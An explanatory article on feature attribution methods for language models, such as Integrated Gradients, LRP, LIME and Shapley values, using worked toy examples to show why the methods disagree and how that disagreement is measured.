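# Why feature attribution methods for language models are hard to choose between

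## What attribution methods compute

A feature attribution method explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each piece of the input a number, the attribution score, for how much that piece contributed to the output. In a language model the pieces are words or fragments of words, and most tools show the scores as colours over the text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), counts dozens of such methods proposed in the past decade.

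In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four attribution methods to a sentiment classifier, a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They had built it from BERT, a Google language model. The review contained the name "eastwood". One method gave the name the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a score in between. A developer who suspected that the classifier treats certain people's names as a sign of a good film could not tell from these scores whether the suspicion had gained or lost support.

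Classifiers do learn shortcuts, so a suspicion that one has done so is worth checking. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT classifiers largely ignore the text of a review once it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. The attribution scores highlighted words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Nobody could have seen this from the accuracy figure. A developer or auditor therefore wants attribution scores to show which words a decision depended on, especially words that no sensible person would have used.

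### From a review to a number

A language model works on numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the model learned in training. The model's layers transform these lists step by step. Almost all current language models are transformers, in which positions exchange information through attention. At each position, multiple attention heads assign weights to the other positions, and these weights determine how much information flows in from each.

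The model's last step produces a logit, which can be any real number, for each possible answer. The softmax (or the sigmoid, if there are only two answers) turns logits into probabilities. A sentiment classifier needs one or two logits. A text generator has one for every token in its vocabulary, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains.

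An attribution method explains one number, the model score, which could be the logit for "positive", its probability, or the logarithm of that probability. Many methods also need a baseline, an input that represents the absence of content. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies this by noting that when people blame a cause for an event, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The baseline for an image might be a black picture, but text has no obvious counterpart, so people use all-zero embeddings, the average embedding, or a row of BERT's mask tokens (placeholders for hidden words).

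In the formulas below, f(x) is the model score on the input x, xᵢ is the embedding of token i, b is the baseline, and sᵢ is the attribution score of token i.

Two properties come up again and again. The first, completeness, means that the attribution scores add up to the model score on the input minus the model score on the baseline:

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = f(x) − f(b)

If the logit for "positive" is 3.2 on the review and 0.2 on the baseline, the scores from a complete method sum to 3.0, so a score of 1.5 attributes half of the difference to its token. Without completeness, a score of 1.5 can't be interpreted as a share of the difference, and only the order of the tokens or the relative sizes of their scores might mean something.

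Linearity requires that if one model's score is a weighted sum of two other models' scores, c₁f₁ + c₂f₂, its attribution scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of an ensemble, in which several models vote with fixed weights. Linearity also matters within one model. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference between the logits of two verb forms to see why a model preferred one to the other. With a linear method, the attribution scores for that difference are the scores for one verb form minus the scores for the other.

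### Gradients, paths and relevance

The gradient of the model's score measures how fast the score would change if each number in the input changed slightly. Any neural-network library can compute it with one forward pass (running the model) and one backward pass (the same computation that training uses). The user needs the model's weights, so this won't work on a commercial model that only returns text.

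For each token the gradient has as many numbers as the embedding, and the developer wants one colour. The simplest way out is to take the length of the gradient vector:

sᵢ = ‖∇ᵢ f(x)‖

where ∇ᵢ f is the part of the gradient that belongs to token i. "Length" may mean the sum of the absolute values (the L1 norm) or the square root of the sum of squares (the L2 norm). Some researchers take the plain average of the numbers instead. A norm is never negative, so this gradient-norm method cannot separate a word that pushed towards "positive" from one that pushed against it. It isn't linear either, since the norm of a difference is not the difference of the norms.

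Gradient times input multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

sᵢ = ∇ᵢ f(x) · xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the score a sign. The idea comes from linear models, where analysts have long multiplied each coefficient by the value of its feature to see what drove a prediction. If f is linear with no constant term, the products add up to f(x) exactly. For a deep network they generally don't, and Sundararajan and colleagues give a simple example of how large the error can be. Take f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so both gradient methods give the only input a score of zero, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. This problem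 is called saturation.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients as the repair. Instead of taking the gradient only at the input, the method takes it everywhere on a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

sᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢ f(b + α(x − b)) dα

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real input). In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1. This equals the whole change in the output, so completeness holds. It holds in general because, as α grows, f changes at a rate equal to the sum over all tokens of gradient times distance. Adding up that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change, f(x) − f(b), by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

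No one can solve the integral exactly for a real network, so software replaces it with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

sᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∇ᵢ f(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1 to m

Each point requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. If the attribution scores don't add up to roughly f(x) − f(b), as completeness requires, the sum needs more points. With a single point and a baseline of zeros, the formula reduces to gradient times input.

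"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends the all-zero embedding as the baseline for text, while acknowledging that it corresponds to no valid text. The paper argues that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so a vector of length zero represents the limit of unimportance.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards through the network, but it passes along shares of the output where the gradient methods pass along rates of change. It starts with the logit and treats it as a quantity of "relevance" to divide up. Each neuron hands its relevance down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them put in:

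Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) ] · Rⱼ

In this formula, zᵢ is the output of the lower neuron, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to the upper neuron j, and zⱼ is the total that arrived at j. The small number ε prevents division by a number close to zero. Suppose two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a total of 4, and the upper neuron holds relevance 2. The two neurons then receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5 (ignoring ε). Each neuron passes down all its relevance, so the relevances in every layer add up to the logit. A token's attribution score is the sum of the relevances of all the numbers in its embedding.

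This principle is harder to apply in a transformer. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and normalisation layers divide by a standard deviation that does too, so there is no obvious way to say how much each factor contributed. Arras and colleagues describe two approaches. One, from 2022, treats the attention weights and standard deviations as constants, so no relevance flows into them. The other, AttnLRP (2024), splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. It then propagates the attention weights' share back through the softmax with a rule that doesn't preserve the total. The network's constant terms, called biases, also absorb some relevance. Arras and colleagues note that the relevance scores sum to the logit exactly only when every bias is zero, and that developers can set the biases to zero to test their code.

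Both versions of LRP can run in one backward pass, as gradient times input with a few altered derivatives. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same shortcut on a forecasting model. But LRP takes substantial engineering work, because someone has to work out a rule for every type of layer. A related method, ALTI-Logit, also splits the logit into contributions. It uses a second, specially designed forward pass and doesn't trace the output of the feed-forward blocks any further back. Arras and colleagues adapted ALTI-Logit to Meta's Llama models but decided not to adapt it to BERT, because that would have meant redesigning much of the algorithm.

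### Taking words out

A blunter approach is to delete a word and see what happens:

sᵢ = f(x) − f(x without token i)

Removing each token in turn and measuring the change in the model's score requires access only to that score, and takes n + 1 forward passes for a review of n tokens. The difficulty is that there are several ways to remove a token. You can delete it and close the gap, replace it with a mask token, or leave it in place and block the attention heads from it, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) does. The model receives different information in each case, so the attribution score can differ too.

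Removing one word at a time also causes problems when one word's effect depends on another. For example, a classifier's logit for "positive" might be 0 on an empty text, −1 on "not", −2 on "bad" and +1 on "not bad". Removing "not" from "not bad" lowers the logit from 1 to −2, so "not" gets a score of 3. Removing "bad" lowers it from 1 to −1, so "bad" gets 2. The scores add up to 5, although the logit for "not bad" is only 1 higher than for the empty text, because both scores include the effect of combining the two words.

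LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, removes many words at once, at random, and fits a simple model to the results. For a text it goes like this:

1. Make many damaged copies of the review, each with a random number of randomly chosen words left in.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the model score.
3. Give each copy a weight, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Copies with few words missing count for more.
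4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which words are present, with at most K words in it.

The coefficients of that linear model are the attribution scores, and every word outside the K chosen ones gets zero. LIME works with any classifier, since it uses only inputs and outputs. It does not guarantee completeness, because the linear model's score for the review can differ from the classifier's.

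LIME requires one forward pass for each perturbed copy of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues report that 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest, which is much lighter to run than a neural network. Explaining one prediction from an image network of the time took about ten minutes. For large language models, *AtMan* (2023) puts LIME and the related method SHAP at several hundred thousand forward passes and calls that impractical. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who fit a linear model of the same general kind to text generators, use between 32 and 256. The counts can differ this much because the user chooses the number of copies, and scoring whole sentences requires estimating far fewer coefficients than scoring every token.

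Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of a group among its members. Let the words enter the text one after another in random order, and write down how much the model score changes as each one arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. As a formula:

sᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

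The sum runs over every set S of words that doesn't contain word i. |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the model's score when only those words are present. The factorial fraction is the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i when all the words are put in random order.

In the "not bad" example, adding "not" first changes the logit from 0 to −1, and adding it second changes the logit from −2 to 1. These changes, −1 and 3, average to 1. For "bad" the two changes are −2 and 2, which average to 0. The scores add up to 1, the difference in logit between the full text and the empty text. Shapley values always add up to this difference because the changes do so in every order, so they are complete. They are also linear.

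The catch is the number of sets. The film-review sentences that Bastings and colleagues used average 20 tokens, and 20 tokens have 2²⁰ subsets, a little over a million, each of which needs a forward pass. Sarpong and Commey call exact computation generally infeasible beyond 20 features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of ways to approximate the values. The general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with a different weight for the damaged copies:

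weight = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

Here k is the number of words still present and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. Lundberg and Lee proved that with this weight, and with all the copies included, the linear fit returns the Shapley values exactly. The weights are very uneven. In a text of 20 words, a copy that keeps one word has a weight of 0.05, and a copy that keeps ten has a weight of about a millionth. The formula gives infinity for the empty text and the full text, so the fit must match the model on those two, which is why the attributions satisfy completeness. In practice, people use only a sample of the copies and get an estimate of the Shapley values.

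Lundberg and Lee also proved that, among scores in the linear form LIME uses, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions, one of which is completeness under another name. The theorem takes v(S) as given, so it does not show that SHAP is the one correct method, though people sometimes read it that way. Someone still has to define the model's score "with only these words". Lundberg and Lee define it as the average score over all inputs that share those words. Almost nobody can compute that average, so people approximate it by filling the gaps with values from other inputs regardless of context or, with less computation, with one fixed stand-in. Sarpong and Commey cite work that found four different quantities called Shapley values in the literature on model explanation.

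### Attention weights

A transformer already computes attention weights, so they are convenient to use as attribution scores. Each input token's score is the attention weight it receives from the position that produces the output, averaged over heads and layers. This requires one forward pass and no gradients, as long as the software lets the user see the weights.

An attention weight only scales a vector that the head computes from the token, though, so a large weight moves very little information if that vector is short. Ferrando and colleagues describe variants that use the length of the weighted vector instead. Also, by the upper layers, the vector at the position of "eastwood" already contains information from the rest of the sentence, so attention to that position isn't quite attention to that word.

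*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) proposed two ways to trace attention weights back to the input. Both account for residual connections, which add new content at each position to what was already there. Attention rollout averages each layer's table of weights with a table in which every position attends only to itself, then multiplies the resulting tables across layers. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from an input token to the top layer. For d layers and n tokens, rollout takes on the order of d·n² steps, while attention flow takes on the order of d²·n⁴. With 12 layers and a 200-token review, that is about half a million steps for rollout and 230 billion for attention flow.

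*AtMan* points out that rollout doesn't take into account the output it is meant to explain. Its colours for "positive" and for "negative" would therefore be identical.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed AT2 for text generators. It keeps the attention heads separate and learns a coefficient for each, so a token's attribution score is a weighted sum of the attention it gets from every head. To find the coefficients, they removed random sets of tokens, 32 times for each of 2,000 training examples, and fitted the coefficients to the measured effects. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, once per model. Explaining a new output then takes less than half the time of one forward pass.

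### One name, many settings

The names of these methods suggest a choice among eight or ten. The table shows how much each name leaves open.

| Method | Needs from the model | Model runs for n tokens | What the user still has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | Model score; L1 norm, L2 norm or mean |
| Gradient times input | Gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | Model score |
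| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 20 to 1,000 forward and backward | Model score; baseline; number of steps |
| LRP | Access to every layer | 1 forward, 1 altered backward | Model score; rule for each type of layer |
| Removing one token | Model score only | n + 1 forward | Model score; how to remove a token |
| LIME | Model score only | 1 forward per damaged copy | Model score; how to remove; number of copies; σ; K |
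| Exact Shapley values | Model score only | 2ⁿ forward | Model score; how to fill the gaps |
| Kernel SHAP | Model score only | 1 forward per damaged copy | Model score; how to fill the gaps; number of copies |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights | 1 forward | Which position to trace back from |
| AT2 | Attention weights | Under 1 extra forward, after about 64,000 in training | Training examples |

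Bastings and colleagues tested sixteen configurations of three methods, not counting LIME. Six were versions of the gradient method (logit or probability, with L1, L2 or mean), two were versions of gradient times input, and eight were versions of Integrated Gradients (logit or probability, two baselines, 100 or 1,000 steps).

Not all sixteen versions give different rankings. In their classifier, the probability p is the sigmoid of a single logit, so by the chain rule the gradient of p is the gradient of the logit times p(1 − p). That factor is the same for every token, so switching from logit to probability scales all the attribution scores equally and doesn't change their ranking. The six gradient versions can therefore produce only three different rankings, and the two versions of gradient times input only one. With Integrated Gradients, the switch can change the ranking, because p changes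 along the path from the baseline and the factor changes with it. In a text generator, it can change the ranking even for plain gradients, because the probability of one token depends on the logits of all the others.

Other settings also multiply the versions of a method. For LIME on BERT, Bastings and colleagues list three ways to remove a word: replace it with the unknown-word token, replace it with the mask token, or delete it. With three sample sizes and three values of σ, that makes 27 versions of LIME alone. If a paper or dashboard gives only the method's name, such as "LIME" or "Integrated Gradients", a reader can't reconstruct the computation. Sarpong and Commey want authors to report these choices alongside the scores, and have drawn up a ten-item checklist for doing so.

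## Different methods define importance differently

Two methods can rank the same words in opposite orders, even when neither contains a mistake and every setting is reported so that others can repeat the computation. Models small enough to work out by hand show why.

### Two small models

Suppose a classifier gives each review a negativity score. It adds 1 if the review contains "awful" or "dreadful" (or both), and 0.4 if it contains "slow". Nothing else affects the score, so a review with all three words scores 1.4 and an empty text scores 0.

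Removing only "awful" or only "dreadful" leaves the model's score at 1.4, because the other word is still there. Removing one word at a time therefore gives both words an attribution score of 0. Removing "slow" lowers the model's score to 1.0, so "slow" gets an attribution score of 0.4 and ranks as the most important word in the review.

A developer could just as well start from the empty text and add a single word. "Awful" then gets 1, "dreadful" gets 1 and "slow" gets 0.4, so "slow" ranks last. With Shapley values, "awful" adds 1 in the half of the orders where it comes before "dreadful" and nothing in the other half, so it averages 0.5, as does "dreadful". "Slow" always adds 0.4, so it ranks last again.

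All of these numbers are correct. The removal score of 0 for "awful" means that cutting the word would not make the classifier rate the review as less negative. The keep-alone score of 1 means that "awful" could have produced a high score on its own. Shapley values divide up the 1.4, so they add up to it, while the removal scores add up to 0.4 and the keep-alone scores to 2.4.

Methods can disagree about the sign of a word's score as well as its rank. Suppose "not bad" has a stronger joint effect than in the earlier example. The score for "positive" is 0 with neither word, −1 with "not" alone, −3 with "bad" alone, and 2 with both. Removing "not" lowers the score from 2 to −3, so "not" gets 5. Removing "bad" lowers it from 2 to −1, so "bad" gets 3. A method that keeps only one word at a time gives "not" −1 and "bad" −3. The Shapley value averages the two results for each word, which gives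 "not" 2 and "bad" 0. Depending on the method, "bad" therefore counts as positive, negative or irrelevant.

### Words that are half there

Gradient methods need a model that also accepts inputs between "absent" and "present". Let a, d and s be switches for "awful", "dreadful" and "slow", each 0 when the word is absent and 1 when it is present. The formula

a + d − ad + 0.4s

gives the classifier's score on every possible text, since the term −ad takes back the double count when both words are there. For "not bad", with switches n and b, the formula is

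−n − 3b + 6nb

At the full text, where every switch is 1, the gradient with respect to a is 1 − d = 0, the one for d is 1 − a = 0, and the one for s is 0.4. In the other model, the gradients are −1 + 6b = 5 for n and −3 + 6n = 3 for b. These equal the removal scores because each formula is a straight line in any one switch when the others are fixed, so its slope is the drop from switching that word off. Gradient times input gives the same numbers, since it multiplies each gradient by 1.

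Integrated Gradients from an all-zero baseline turns all the switches up together, from α = 0 to α = 1, and averages each switch's gradient along the way. "Awful" gets the average of 1 − α, which is 0.5. "Not" gets the average of −1 + 6α, which is 2, and "bad" gets the average of −3 + 6α, which is 0. These scores equal the Shapley values because both methods split a joint effect equally among the words involved. When k words have an effect only together, the formula contains the product of their k switches. The product's gradient with respect to each switch is αᵏ⁻¹, which averages to 1/k, the share that Shapley values give each word.

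| Method | "awful" | "dreadful" | "slow" | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one word | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 5 | 3 |
| Gradient at the full text | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 5 | 3 |
| Keep one word alone | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | −1 | −3 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 |

However, which methods agree depends on how the model treats half-present words. The formula a + d − a²d + 0.4s gives the same score as the original on all eight possible texts. Its gradient for "awful" at the full text is 1 − 2ad = −1, so the gradient method now treats "awful" as evidence against a negative review. Integrated Gradients gives "awful" 1/3 and "dreadful" 2/3. In real reviews each word is either present or absent, so no test on them could distinguish the two formulas, and removal and Shapley scores are the same for both. Similarly, a real language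 model's behaviour between an all-zero embedding and a real one affects gradient-based scores, but its training includes no such inputs.

### Interactions cause most of the trouble

If we delete the term −ad from the first formula and 6nb from the second, all five methods give 1, 1 and 0.4 to the words in the review, and −1 and −3 to "not" and "bad". The deleted terms are interactions, which are effects that words have only in combination.

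More generally, for a fixed input and way of removing words, the model score splits into a constant, a main effect for each word, and an interaction for each set of two or more words. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) used such a split to compare three methods for tabular data, which correspond to keeping a feature alone, Shapley values and removal. Keeping a feature alone counts its main effect and no interactions. Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the features involved. Removal counts every interaction in full for every feature involved, which is why "not" and "bad" each got the whole 6 on top of their main effects. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) proved that if these methods remove features in the same way, the difference between any two of them is a weighted sum of interactions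 only.

But the methods can also agree when words interact. Suppose four words form a ring in which neighbouring pairs have interactions of +1, −1, +1 and −1. Each word takes part in one positive and one negative interaction, which cancel, so all three methods give each word only its main effect.

Methods can also disagree when there are no interactions. Plain gradients can differ from the other methods even when a model has only one input, as in the earlier saturation example. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) trained a small network on 2,000 simulated cases in which the outcome was the sum of four effects plus noise, with no interactions. One feature had an average value of 2, and each one-unit increase in it raised the outcome by one unit. Its gradient was about 1 in every case, while its gradient times input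 was 2 on average. Integrated Gradients, with the average case as its baseline, measured how far the feature was from its average value, so the scores centred on zero. Koenen and Wright conclude that most disagreement comes from what the methods measure and which baseline they use, and much less from some explanations being better than others. Their simulation supports this for tables of numbers with known effects.

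### Putting interacting words together

If interactions between features cause the disagreement, one remedy is to score those features together. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad (2026) prove that when features are grouped, the explanation methods they study disagree only because of interactions between groups. Those interactions also cause disagreement among faithfulness metrics, the formulas people use to rank methods. When the groups don't interact, a single explanation is best on all of these metrics.

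In the review, removing a group, keeping only that group and computing Shapley values all give 1 for {"awful", "dreadful"}, 2 for {"not", "bad"} and 0.4 for "slow". Integrated Gradients also gives 1 and 2 for the two-word groups if the developer adds up the scores within each group. Plain gradients again differ, with sums of 0 and 8.

Laberge and Ahmad's algorithm finds the groups by starting with single features or small image patches. At each step, it picks the group whose measured importance differs most depending on whether the group is removed or kept alone, and merges it with the group it interacts with most strongly. In images, it merges only neighbouring patches so that each group stays in one piece. The algorithm reduced disagreement in tests on tables and images.

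Text would be harder to group because "not" can be far from the word it negates, so a rule that merges only neighbours would miss some of the most important interactions. The groups would also change from one review to the next, because "not" belongs with "bad" in one sentence and with "only" in another. If most words in a sentence depend on each other, merging could continue until only one group is left. All the methods that start from the same baseline would then agree perfectly, but the only score would be the difference between the model's scores for the text and the baseline, which the developer already knew. In their conference slides, Laberge and Ahmad leave open how to interpret a group's contribution. A score for "eastwood's best film", for example, would not show the developer whether the name "eastwood" caused the problem.

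Grouping words can also change the shares of words outside the group. Suppose a model adds 1 to its output only if "over", "the" and "moon" are all present. Each word has a Shapley value of 1/3. If "the moon" is treated as one unit, each of the two units gets 1/2, so the share of "the moon" falls from 2/3 to 1/2 and the share of "over" rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Zheng, Deng and Zhang call this kind of mismatch an attribution conflict in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*. It could arise in a language model even if no one groups words deliberately, because tokenizers split some words into several pieces and leave others whole. A name split into three pieces can receive more of a shared effect than a name left whole.

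*GRANITE* instead keeps the features separate and splits the data into regions where they interact less. Among texts that contain "not", for example, adding "bad" raises the score from −1 to 2, so "bad" gets 3 from every method in the table. Herbinger and colleagues split a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals up to three times in succession. Averaged over repeated runs, this left 3% to 4% of the original disagreement between the removal and keep-alone scores of individual cases. The rental models had ten features, including the hour and whether it was a working day. A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and three splits would cover very few of the words that can change what "bad" means. Herbinger and colleagues warn that even tabular data may need many regions if effects change gradually.

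### Five choices behind every score

Sarpong and Commey trace differences between methods to five choices: a value function, a reference, a path, a perturbation distribution and a conservation rule. Not every method involves all five, but changing any one of these choices can change the scores in the small models above.

The value function gives the model's score "with only these words", which depends on how missing words are handled. Suppose a model scores 1 for any text containing "San" and 0 otherwise, ignoring "Francisco", and the two words always appear together, in half of all texts. For a text that contains both, one option is to replace a missing word with whatever other texts have in its place, regardless of context. "San" then gets a Shapley value of 0.5 and "Francisco" gets 0. Another option is to average only over texts that contain the words still present. Every text with "Francisco"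 also has "San", so either word alone raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1, and each gets 0.25. Herbinger and colleagues identify two sources of disagreement, interactions and this kind of dependence between features.

Statisticians disagree about which option is right. As Sarpong and Commey recount, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend ignoring context because, they argue, the alternative confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that ignoring context means running the model on inputs that never occur, such as "San" without "Francisco". A score of 0.25 for a word the model ignores is misleading for a developer who wants to know what the model uses, but fair for someone who wants to know which words help predict the model's output.

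Integrated Gradients scores depend on the baseline, which is the reference input the method compares against. With the empty text as the baseline, "not" gets a score of 2 and "bad" gets 0. With "not" as the baseline, "not" gets 0 and "bad" gets 3. Completeness holds in both cases because the total that the scores must add up to also changes, from 2 to 3.

The path is the route from the baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients takes a straight line, but the developer could also turn "not" all the way up before turning up "bad". The scores are then −1 for "not" and 3 for "bad". In the opposite order, they are 5 for "not" and −3 for "bad". Sarpong and Commey show that the path affects how the total is divided among the features, while the total itself depends only on the endpoints.

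The perturbation distribution determines which damaged copies of the text count, and how much. It matters most for LIME. If σ is very small, the copies with one word missing dominate the fit, and LIME gives the three words in the review 0, 0 and 0.4, the same scores as removal. If σ is so large that all copies count equally, it gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Raising σ can therefore move "slow" from first place to last. With equal weights, LIME also differs from Shapley values once three words interact. It gives each word in "over the moon" 1/4, while Shapley values give each 1/3. Game theorists call this equally weighted score the Banzhaf value. It isn't complete, since the three scores add up to only 3/4.

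The conservation rule matters for methods like LRP. Suppose a transformer produces the 6nb term by multiplying an attention weight that depends on "not" by a vector that comes from "bad". A rule that treats attention weights as constants passes all 6 to "bad", for totals of −1 and 3. A rule that splits the product equally passes 3 to each, for totals of 2 and 0. (This leaves out what happens inside the softmax.)

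Sarpong and Commey go too far in concluding that disagreement between two methods that differ in these choices reveals little because it "reflects the choices, not the model". Removal gives "awful" 0 and keeping it alone gives 1 only because the model treats "awful" and "dreadful" as substitutes. A purely additive model would produce no gap. As long as both methods define absence the same way, a gap between them shows that the model makes the word interact with others, which is often useful to know. Their warning does hold when the baseline, the removal procedure and the model score all differ at once, because then nobody can tell what caused the gap.

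### Can axioms pick the winner?

A popular way to choose a method is to write down conditions that any reasonable attribution should meet and see which method meets them all. Shapley values meet four such conditions. The scores must add up to the total (completeness). Two words that make the same difference in every context must get equal scores (symmetry). A word that never makes a difference must get 0 (the dummy axiom). The scores must also satisfy linearity. Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one way of dividing the total meets all four. Proponents argue that users who want these properties should therefore use Shapley values.

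The mathematics is sound, and "not bad" is a short example of it. The model's score is the sum of three parts: −1 whenever "not" is present, −3 whenever "bad" is present, and 6 when both are. In the part worth 6, the words are interchangeable, so symmetry and completeness give each a score of 3. In the part worth −1, "bad" makes no difference, so the dummy axiom gives it 0 and completeness gives "not" −1. Likewise, in the part worth −3, "not" gets 0 and "bad" gets −3. By linearity, each word's final score is the sum of its scores in the three parts, so "not" must get 2 and "bad" must get 0.

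But this proof, like Lundberg and Lee's, takes the table of model scores for every set of words as given. In the "San Francisco" example, (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25) are Shapley values for different tables, and both satisfy all four axioms. "Francisco" gets 0.25 in the second case even though the model ignores it. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the table rather than the model. The axioms therefore single out one method only after the developer has chosen how to compute the scores in the table, which is the choice in dispute.

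Integrated Gradients also has uniqueness theorems. Sarpong and Commey list several sets of axioms that single it out, each within a class of methods fixed beforehand. Its formula is the same as the Aumann–Shapley rule, an older method from economics for sharing costs. For the model a + d − a²d + 0.4s, Integrated Gradients gives "awful" 1/3 and Shapley values give it 1/2. Each method is the only one that meets its own list of axioms, so uniqueness is not a reason to choose one over the other.

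Users also probably don't need all four axioms. Completeness is essential for reporting that a word accounts for a third of the score, but not for finding out whether an edit would change the score. The removal scores for the review measure the effect of an edit exactly, even though they aren't complete. Linearity is useful for explaining why a model preferred one verb form to another, but a developer who only wants a list of suspicious words may never use it. Sarpong and Commey also cite a theorem that no method can combine completeness and linearity with a certain kind of faithfulness, so requiring both axioms may rule out faithfulness that some users need.

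Symmetry seems reasonable for "awful" and "dreadful". In "not bad" it forces an equal split of the 6, although many readers would credit "not" with reversing "bad". The half given to "bad" happens to cancel its main effect, so "bad" scores 0 even though it changes the output by 3. The dummy axiom doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees that a word the table of scores doesn't depend on gets 0, but not that a word with a score of 0 has no effect.

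Satisfying the axioms doesn't make a method suitable for a particular job, either. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, whom Sarpong and Commey cite, gave counterexamples for the task of choosing which features to keep. The same problem arises in the review. A developer who used Shapley values to choose the two words that best preserve its negativity score would keep "awful" and "dreadful", for a score of 1.0. Keeping "awful" and "slow" would preserve all 1.4.

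## How often methods disagree, and what practitioners do about it

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used LIME, SHAP or gradient methods in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the attribution scores disagree.

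The practitioners counted two explanations as disagreeing if they had different sets of top features (21 people, who typically look at the top five to ten), opposite signs (19), a different order among the top features (18), or a reversed order between two features the practitioner cared about, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision (16). They didn't count differences in the raw numbers. Twenty-four of them thought those numbers weren't comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of a total.

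### Measuring disagreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that methods A and B have in common:

|top_k(A) ∩ top_k(B)| / k

Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if both methods give it the same sign. Rank agreement counts it only if it has the same position in both lists, and signed rank agreement requires the same sign and the same position. The remaining two metrics compare full rankings of a chosen set of features. One is Spearman's rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. Many other papers use Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order. A τ of 0 means the methods agree on half the pairs, as random rankings would on average, and a τ of 0.2 means they agree on 60%.

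How much two methods appear to disagree depends heavily on the measure. Suppose one method ranks four words as "awful", "dreadful", "slow", "plot", and another ranks them as "dreadful", "slow", "plot", "awful". With k = 4, feature agreement is perfect and rank agreement is zero. Kendall's τ is also zero, and Spearman's correlation is −0.2.

For text, Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, to sort news items into four topics. They explained its predictions on 7,600 test items with LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They compared each method's top k features, with k set to 11, a quarter of the average text length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which they describe as disagreement on over 90% of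 the top features.

That description overstates the problem, because it counts a word that moves from third to fourth place as a disagreement. Two random rankings of 44 words would score about 0.02 on this measure and about 0.25 on feature agreement. The plain gradient and gradient times input reached a feature agreement of 0.61, so they shared six or seven of their top 11 words. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4. These methods overlap well beyond chance, but not enough for a developer to treat them as interchangeable.

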